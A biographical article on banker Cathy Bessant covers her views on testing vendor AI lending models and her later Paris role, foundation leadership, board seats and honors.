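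1. It asks the vendor, under a confidentiality agreement, what data the model learned from, how the vendor tested it and where it performs badly.
2. It runs several thousand of its own old loans through the model and checks whether the borrowers with low scores were the ones who failed to repay.
3. It changes one fact at a time. If the woman's score rises from 55 to 64 when only her ZIP code changes, her address has cost her the loan.
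4. It compares approval rates for different groups of applicants with similar finances. Many American neighborhoods are racially segregated, so a model that relies on addresses can discriminate by race without ever using race as an input.

These tests work only on data the bank can see. If the vendor adds its own data, such as shopping records, the bank can't change those entries to see how they affect the model's results. It may find that the model treats some people oddly without learning why. The bank then has to either persuade the vendor to open the model to the bank or an independent examiner or, as a strict reading of Bessant's rule requires, do without the model.

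US regulators already expected much of this. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. It applied to Bank of America when Bessant spoke. The guidance asked banks to document their models, have people independent of the builders test them, monitor them in use, and make the board and senior managers responsible for the whole process. The same principles covered models bought from vendors. A bank was supposed to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, testing and limits. The regulators accepted that vendors keep some details secret, and wanted banks to rely more on testing the results when that happened.

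The guidance therefore allowed a kind of purchase that Bessant's words seem to rule out. But she never defined "understand," and if thorough outside testing counts as understanding, she was asking for roughly what regulators had expected for seven years. That reading is more likely, since a technology chief speaking at a conference would normally describe the bank's existing practice. Her remarks were still useful, because a start-up may never have read the guidance but would listen to a customer with Bank of America's budget.

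### Transparency and accountability

Schrag concluded from the council's first meeting that the public call for transparency about how algorithms decide "may be misplaced," according to the Belfer Center. "The real issue is human accountability," he said. His view seems to conflict with Bessant's emphasis. David Eaves, another member, accepted that transparency was one way to get accountability but thought other ways might sometimes be fairer or more effective.

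In the loan example, transparency would mean that the applicant, or at least the bank, can find out how the model reached 55. Accountability would mean that a particular person at the bank has to answer for the refusal, can reverse it, and faces some consequence if the model keeps making the same mistake. The bank could publish the entire formula without giving the applicant anyone to contact about the refusal, or keep the formula secret and still give her a quick, fair review.

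Bessant and Schrag disagree less than their wording suggests, because they were talking about different audiences. Schrag was answering demands that the public be able to see inside algorithms, while Bessant mostly wanted the bank to have "transparency into what we are doing." Schrag's idea of accountability nearly requires this, since an executive can't answer for a decision that nobody at the bank can explain. Bessant also came close to his position after the November meeting, when she said technical experts "cannot separate themselves from the outcomes they're creating." But that remark spreads responsibility across a large group, and if every engineer is a little responsible for a bad model, a customer still doesn't know who has to fix it.

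During the pandemic, the bank's fraud filter wrongly froze some people's unemployment benefits. The case supports Schrag's view, because enough staff with the authority to review complaints would have released the money, while publishing the filter's rules would not have.

### Jobs and regulation

Bessant blamed executives for some of the fear about jobs. Shareholders like to hear about automation, and employees hear the same speeches. She told the Bloomberg Invest conference in New York that much of the anxiety in the industry was "fear we've created," American Banker reported in *Banks scaring staff with automation talk, BofA's Bessant says*. She maintained that the bank automated tasks to free people for other work rather than to eliminate their positions.

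She wanted schools to prepare people for the new jobs, and employers to describe skills in common terms so that a worker could carry them from one industry to another. At the conference that Worth transcribed, she said there was "not a chance" that countries would harmonize their rules on technology. She expected each country to act alone and try to outdo the others.

Her case for retraining was partly commercial. She told Crosman that worried employees are distracted and give poor service, which had become very expensive now that customers complain on social media. That gives a bank much more reason to retrain the people it intends to keep than those whose work disappears. Bank of America has not published how many people in the second group found other jobs there.

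## Vice chair in Paris, the foundation, board seats and honors

Bessant moved out of technology as part of a broad change in Bank of America's leadership. On August 26, 2021, the bank announced that two of its most senior executives, Anne Finucane and Bessant's former boss Tom Montag, would retire at the end of the year, according to Axios' *Anne Finucane, pioneer in climate finance, retires from Bank of America* (2021). On September 10, Brian Moynihan rearranged his management team, adding five people and making Bessant vice chair for global strategy, working from Paris.

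Moynihan divided her old division between two executives:

- Aditya Bhasin became chief technology and information officer, in charge of technology for the whole bank, including infrastructure and information security. He had run technology for the consumer and wealth management businesses.
- Tom Scrivener became chief operations executive, in charge of processing. He had run operations for the same businesses, and he kept responsibility for the bank's work on forgiving pandemic loans to small firms.

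In a letter to staff that Bank of America published, Moynihan gave only one reason for the split, "Cathy's move to Europe." CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, suggested that such a split lets a technology chief focus on newer technology. The combined job may also have been too large to hand to one newcomer.

### The Paris post

"Vice chair" was an executive title, and Paul Donofrio and Purna Saggurti received it the same day as Bessant. Donofrio would oversee sustainable finance, and Saggurti would report to the head of corporate and investment banking.

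Bank of America described Bessant's job as working with its European boards on strategy, governance and relations with clients and regulators. Banking Exchange's *Bank of America's New-Look Leadership Team* identifies these as the boards of the bank's European subsidiaries. Bank of America's *Anne Finucane* mentions two of these subsidiaries: Bank of America Europe, a Dublin bank with more than €70 billion in assets, and BofA Securities Europe, a securities dealer in Paris. Each is a separate company whose directors answer to European regulators for how it is run, so headquarters can't treat it as a department. Someone has to make sure that the subsidiary's plans fit the parent's and that the parent's plans are legal where the subsidiary operates.

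Two people who did some of this work were also about to leave the bank. Finucane chaired the Dublin bank, and Sanaz Zaimi ran the Paris company, which she had helped build after Brexit. Bessant's biographies don't list a seat on either board, so she probably advised the directors without being one.

The new job carried much less direct authority. As technology chief, she had led a huge staff and could decide which systems the bank kept. Bernie Mensah, the bank's president of international, ran the business in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. There is no record of Bessant having a large staff or budget in Paris, but she stayed on the executive management team and apparently still reported to Moynihan. American Banker ranked her tenth among the most powerful women in banking in 2022. It had ranked her first in three earlier years and put her in its Hall of Fame in a fourth.

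Bessant talked about the work at a CNBC event, probably in October 2021. She suggested that the bank had focused too much on the United States and now wanted to engage more with policymakers abroad. She said governments were changing their rules so fast, and becoming so independent of each other, that a single approach no longer worked. But the bank still had to plan globally, and she gave its suppliers as an example. The supply chain crisis of 2021 had affected some foreign suppliers, and the bank had to replace them quickly, in some cases with its own services, which it meant to keep. No public source describes a particular decision in Europe that she changed.

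Bessant retired from the bank at the end of December 2023, as Charlotte Regional Business Alliance's *Cathy Bessant tapped to lead Foundation For The Carolinas* (2023) had reported in September. She explained her decision in general terms, saying that a person can feel satisfied with what they have contributed but "know that it's time to do something else," according to American Banker's *Truist taps ex-BofA executive Cathy Bessant to serve on board* (2026).

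### Foundation For The Carolinas

Bessant had chaired the board of her next employer, Foundation For The Carolinas, from 2009 to 2014, according to WFAE's *Bank of America executive to lead Foundation for the Carolinas*. In those years the foundation moved to its present headquarters in central Charlotte and reached $1 billion in assets. The foundation's own publication, PhilanthropyFOCUS, calls her the board's longest-serving chair.

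The board had been looking for a chief executive for a year and a half when it chose Bessant. She told Axios, in *Foundation For The Carolinas names Bank of America exec as new CEO*, that after deciding to leave the bank she asked the board's chair, Arrington Mixon, whether she could be considered. Business North Carolina's *Foundation for the Carolinas taps Bessant for CEO*, citing the Charlotte Business Journal, reports that Bessant had first sat on the search committee and later left it. It doesn't say when she left, so it is unclear how involved she was in the search before she became a candidate. The committee used an outside search firm, and a board member told WFAE that it reviewed hundreds of applications.

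She started in January 2024. The foundation then had a staff of 182 and an annual budget of nearly $17 million, both far smaller than those of her old division, but it held more than $4 billion of donors' charitable money. A donor might put $100,000 into a fund there, take the tax deduction that year, and recommend grants from it over the next ten years. The foundation invests the money, checks the recipients and pays the grants.

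When Bessant retired, Foundation for the Carolinas (2026) credited her with leading it to more than $5 billion in assets and, in 2025, to a record of more than $1 billion in grants and a record 139 new funds. *Record Year* (2026), which the foundation published in June, puts the number of new funds at 140.

The totals are a poor measure of her own work, because donors make most of the decisions. Foundation for the Carolinas' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows that fundholders recommended 98 percent of the grants in 2025. The foundation's own boards and committees chose where about $13 million went. The report's preliminary accounts, not yet audited, also make the record look less impressive:

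| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets at year end | $4.85 billion | $5.23 billion |
| Contributions to funds | $761 million | $656 million |
| All grants | $911 million | $1,010 million |
| Grants paid on behalf of others | $42 million | $134 million |
| Grants without those | $870 million | $876 million |

The grants "on behalf of others" seem to be mainly payments from funds that nonprofits set up at the foundation for their own use. Excluding them, grants rose less than 1 percent. Contributions fell about 14 percent, so the growth in assets must have come mostly from investment gains. Assets had slipped to $5.1 billion by the end of March 2026, according to Foundation for the Carolinas' *Foundation Financials* (2026).

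Bessant had more say over the foundation's own projects. The largest was the $90 million restoration of the Carolina Theatre, a 1920s movie palace that had stood empty for nearly 50 years. The project began well before she took over, and the theater reopened in March 2025. In *Cathy Bessant, CEO, Foundation For The Carolinas*, she told Capital Analytics Associates that an alliance with the local Arts & Science Council had raised the council's funding from about $14 million to more than $20 million.

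In April 2025 the foundation and three partners also started Agility Together, a program of workshops for nonprofits under financial pressure. More than 1,000 nonprofit leaders took part in its first year. In a late 2025 survey of 203 nonprofit leaders in the Charlotte area, 86 percent reported harm to their organization's finances, and nearly a third had lost public funding.

### The foundation's work on AI

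The foundation's statement on her retirement also credits Bessant with new partnerships in several areas, including AI. It doesn't name the partners or describe what they did. The annual report published soon afterward doesn't mention AI, which suggests the AI work was small.

The best-documented candidate is Amira, a reading tutor that Read Charlotte, a literacy program under the foundation's umbrella, began testing with local groups in the 2024–25 school year. A child reads aloud to a computer, and the software assesses the reading and responds with short exercises in word recognition, fluency, listening comprehension or vocabulary. It works in English and Spanish. Foundation for the Carolinas' *Philanthropy Focus* (2025) reported that the test had grown to more than 2,600 students in its second year, while Read Charlotte's *Our Initiatives* gives a figure of more than 2,400 students across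 seven partners.

Read Charlotte calls the early feedback promising and the cost affordable, but knowing whether Amira helps would require comparing these children with similar ones who didn't use it. It also isn't clear that Bessant had much to do with the project. Read Charlotte existed before she became chief executive, and nothing on record links her to the choice of Amira.

Foundation for the Carolinas also organized an event on what AI means for charities and advertised it to fundholders and partners through *FFTC Connects*. The page has no date, so the event may have taken place after Bessant left.

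### Leaving the foundation

Bessant retired from the foundation on April 23, 2026, with immediate effect, and agreed to advise its board and managers until the end of the year. Her successor was Laura Yates Clark, whom she had hired from United Way of Greater Charlotte as the foundation's president in May 2024.

Board chair Kieth Cockrell said Bessant had arrived with a three-year agenda that included a plan for her succession, and that the work was complete. She had been there for less than two years and four months. Neither she nor the board gave any other reason for the timing.

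Independent coverage was thin. De la Canal's short report for Charlotte public radio, *Cathy Bessant steps down as head of Foundation for the Carolinas* (2026), mostly relayed a foundation memo that praised her for strengthening its finances. It put the foundation's assets at more than $4 billion, probably an old figure. The praise in the foundation's statement came from Cockrell, who works for Bank of America. There seems to be no outside assessment of her time at the foundation.

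### Board seats

Bessant's main board positions have been:

- Florida Blue, a health insurer: director for 16 years, for part of that time as lead independent director; dates unknown
- Zurich Insurance Group, the Swiss insurer: director since March 2017
- USA Field Hockey, the sport's national governing body: chair during her Paris years and at least until early 2024, and former chair by June 2026
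- Michigan Ross, her old business school: member of the advisory board, which counsels the school but doesn't govern it
- Truist, a Charlotte bank with $549 billion in assets: director since June 2026

She chairs Zurich's audit committee and sits on its remuneration committee and its risk and investment committee, according to Zurich Insurance Group. An audit committee oversees a company's accounts, internal controls and outside auditors, and chairing one is usually among the more demanding jobs on a board. She also sits on the board of Zurich Insurance Company, the group's main operating company.

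Truist announced her appointment to its board on June 8, 2026, less than seven weeks after she left the foundation, and put her on the risk committee. The board has 13 members. American Banker reported that directors receive $110,000 a year in cash and $200,000 in restricted stock, prorated in her case for her time on the board in 2026.

US rules require a large bank to have a risk committee, which approves the bank's main risk policies and checks whether managers follow them. The risks include unpaid loans, market losses, cash shortages, cyberattacks, computer failures and faulty models. The committee doesn't approve individual loans or run the controls. If Truist wanted to use a new AI model to detect fraud, for example, managers would test and approve it, and the committee would ask whether the testing was independent and who would notice if the model began to freeze the wrong accounts.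 Bessant's experience is unusually relevant to the technology part of this work.

She has kept speaking about AI since joining. On November 1, 2026, the Charlotte Regional Business Alliance published *Truist's Hagerman and Bessant Make the Case for Human-Led AI*, in which she and another Truist leader agree that the technology doesn't work without human judgment. She was making a similar point in 2017.

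PhilanthropyFOCUS also reports that Bessant served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and chaired its subcommittee on science education and the workforce from 2018 to 2021. The bank's biography of her omits this post. The starting date is probably wrong, because President Trump did not re-establish the council until October 2019. The council was a standing federal advisory committee, unlike the one-day White House summit, but her subcommittee dealt with education and jobs rather than AI.

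She chaired the Charlotte Chamber of Commerce and was a trustee of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. She and Gene Woods co-chaired a task force on housing and homelessness. She told Capital Analytics Associates that the task force brought people who had been homeless together with bank and hospital executives, and that its work grew into a United Way program.

### Honors

Bessant's best-known honors are for influence in banking. American Banker ranked her first among the most powerful women in banking in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 made her the second member of its Hall of Fame. Truist (2026) describes the ranking as one of "industry influence and execution." According to PhilanthropyFOCUS, she was added to the Hall of Fame for having ranked first three times, so it is not really a separate judgment of her work. Barron's, a financial weekly, put her on its list of the 100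 most influential women in US finance in 2020 and 2021. The trade magazine US Banker once named her the top chief marketing officer.

WatersTechnology named her best chief information officer in 2012. In 2019 it gave her a lifetime achievement award, which her biographies call a "Trailblazer" award, citing her division's cuts in applications and data centers.

The reasons for her inclusion awards are clearer. Disability:IN, a nonprofit that works with companies on employing disabled people, gave her its John D. Kemp Leadership Award in 2021. Bank of America says she received it for promoting disability employment programs among businesses. She had already worked with Disability:IN, which listed her as a conference chair two years earlier. Out & Equal, which campaigns for LGBTQ people at work, gave her its Champion Award for supporting equal treatment of LGBTQ employees. She also ranked first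 on the OUTstanding list of executives who are LGBT allies, which the Financial Times presented.

North Carolina awarded her the Order of the Long Leaf Pine, which its governors give for service to the state. Michigan Ross also lists a distinguished service award from UNC Charlotte, where she had been a trustee, and a lifetime achievement award for women in business from the Charlotte Business Journal. Queens University of Charlotte has a hockey field named Bessant Field, which recognizes both service and the $500,000 the Bessants gave toward building it.
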